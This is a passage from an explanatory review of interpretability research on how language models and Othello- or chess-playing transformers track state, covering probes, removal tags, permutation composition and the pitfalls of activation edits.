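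Information about an object reached the answer through similar steps whether the object appeared in the opening description or was added later. The two cases shared some of the attention heads that carried out the later steps, but the heads for the earlier steps were mostly different.

### A removal tag that ignores the box

Removal is harder to trace because the correct answer omits the removed object. Tang and colleagues trained probes to detect whether an object had never been in a box, was there now, or had been removed. In "remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal at both the word "jar" and the number 2.

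They then erased the information that the probes relied on, at one of these words and one layer at a time. Erasing it at "jar" made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The probes could therefore read the jar's removal at both words, but the model used only the tag on the object, which does not specify a box. A probe alone could not have revealed this difference.

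This kind of tag explains the errors described earlier, such as omitting a pill from one box after a pill was removed from another. Tang and colleagues predicted all three kinds of error from the tag and then wrote stories that produced them, which makes their account more convincing than the edits alone would.

Cancelling the tag repaired many of the failures. When two boxes had held the same kind of object, it restored the missing object in 73 percent of Code Llama's failures and 74 percent of Llama's. When the text removed an object from the wrong box, the figures were 66 and 59 percent. When an object left one box and later entered another, cancelling the tag repaired only 24 percent of Code Llama's failures, probably because the model must also work out which operation came last. The figure for Llama was 50 percent, but this is based on only a few cases because Llama rarely made this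 error. All these rates come from the layer that worked best, so editing a layer chosen in advance might repair fewer failures.

The researchers did not find the full mechanism for removal. They saw signs of a weaker one that does take the box into account.

### Networks trained to combine rearrangements

Models trained specifically to track rearrangements work differently. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* examined GPT-2 and Pythia models trained on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. The models had to give the current arrangement after each permutation, and each used one of two methods.

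The associative method merges neighbouring permutations, so each layer doubles the number of steps it has combined. If a_t is the permutation at step t, the activations at that step after layer l represent

h_{t,l} = a_{t−2^l+1} … a_t

After three layers, for example, they represent the combined effect of the last eight permutations. This specifies how to rearrange the objects, but not where any of them is until it includes every permutation from the beginning.

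The parity-associative method first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements. It then merges neighbouring steps to find the rest of the answer.

To tell the methods apart, the researchers changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the final arrangement. They then restored the original activations at one layer for some number of steps from the beginning, and measured

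(D_restored − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

D is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the changed answer. A result of 1 means the restored activations brought back the original prediction, and 0 means they had no effect. In networks using the associative method, the number of steps that had to be restored roughly doubled from one layer to the next, as expected from repeated merging, because the effect of the first permutation moves to later and later positions. In the other networks, restoring some groups of activations brought back everything about the answer except whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

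These results rule out several alternatives, including step-by-step simulation, but the researchers caution that this does not prove a network follows either method exactly. Networks using the associative method generally performed better on longer sequences. Networks of the same design could learn different methods when only the order of their training data differed, so a mechanism found in one network may be absent from an almost identical one.

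Tang and colleagues suggest that their models did not combine operations in this way because the boxes stories name every object that moves, so a model can retrieve the name instead. Lists of permutations contain nothing comparable to retrieve. Drożdż and Heilbron add that the permutation experiments show transformers can combine state changes, but not that they do so when processing ordinary language.

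### Does assembling an answer count as keeping a world model?

Othello-GPT does not carry a finished board from one move to the next. As another reader of Lin and colleagues' post explained, if a transformer completes the board at its sixth layer, it cannot use that board in the first six layers at the next move. It has to build the new board from the list of moves and partly processed information. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a network that maintains a representation of the board, but in this sense the network rebuilds it every time. A definition of a world model that excludes rebuilding would therefore exclude Othello-GPT as well as language models that work out the contents of a box only when someone asks.

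The systems differ more clearly in how much of the state they assemble. Othello-GPT represents the whole board before it predicts a move, since many squares can affect which moves are legal, while the language models assemble the state of one box.

There is a reasonable case for calling this a world model. The story remains available, so the model loses nothing by waiting for a question, and it avoids working out the contents of six boxes that nobody asks about. If it answered every possible question correctly and consistently, an outside observer could not tell it from a system with a complete record. Chawla and colleagues use "world model" for any internal representation from which the hidden state can be reconstructed, and they distinguish this from a model that predicts how actions will change the state. Even a stored transcript might qualify under this broad definition.

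The counterargument is that a single record keeps answers consistent, because an event that changes the record also changes every answer that depends on it. A system that assembles each answer separately can be right about one box and wrong about another, as happened with the two pills.

On-demand assembly could amount to a world model if it applied the same correct rules to every question. Code Llama and Llama 3.1, released in 2023 and 2024, do not meet that standard in the boxes task. They store removal tags that can affect answers about any box, but a tag does not represent where the object was. A direct test would be to cancel one tag, ask about all seven boxes, and check whether the answers still describe a single possible world.

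### When edits mislead

A network may use a fact even when editing that fact in its activations fails to change the output. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour after one layer, and the next layer restored the original colour. The change lasted only when they repeated it in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers for a strong effect. They suggest that later layers may still use information from before the edit, or that other parts of the network compensate for the damage. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper on which many layers write parts of the board and read them back, so changing one layer's entry leaves the others in place.

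Editing every layer avoids this problem but repeatedly forces the new state on the network. This shows that the signal can control the output, but not how much the network normally depends on it. Chawla and colleagues warn that their own edits, made at all eight layers, may be stronger than necessary.

A strong edit can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the stored fact. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025) reports that edits to a chess-playing transformer had to become exponentially weaker as the list of moves grew longer, or the output stopped making sense. Comparing an edit with others of the same size that store a different state helps to detect this problem, as Beckmann and colleagues did with random intersections in their taxi experiment.

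The editing method can affect the result as much as the network does. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, edited a chess network's stored board with linear probes on its activations and with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features. The edits succeeded 88 percent of the time with linear probes and 41 percent with the autoencoder, judged by the probability of legal moves. A researcher who had tried only the autoencoder might have concluded that the network made little use of its board.

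Successful edits are also evidence only about the networks and positions tested. Nanda and colleagues edited an Othello-GPT trained on random games. Probes read the board less accurately from the version trained on tournament games, with an error rate of at least 9.4 percent, and Vafa and colleagues found that this version often treats identical positions differently. Li and colleagues edited only the activations at the last move and scored only the prediction of the next move. A harder test would change a disc, let the game continue for several moves, and check whether the network updates the board from the edited position or returns to the position produced by the original moves.
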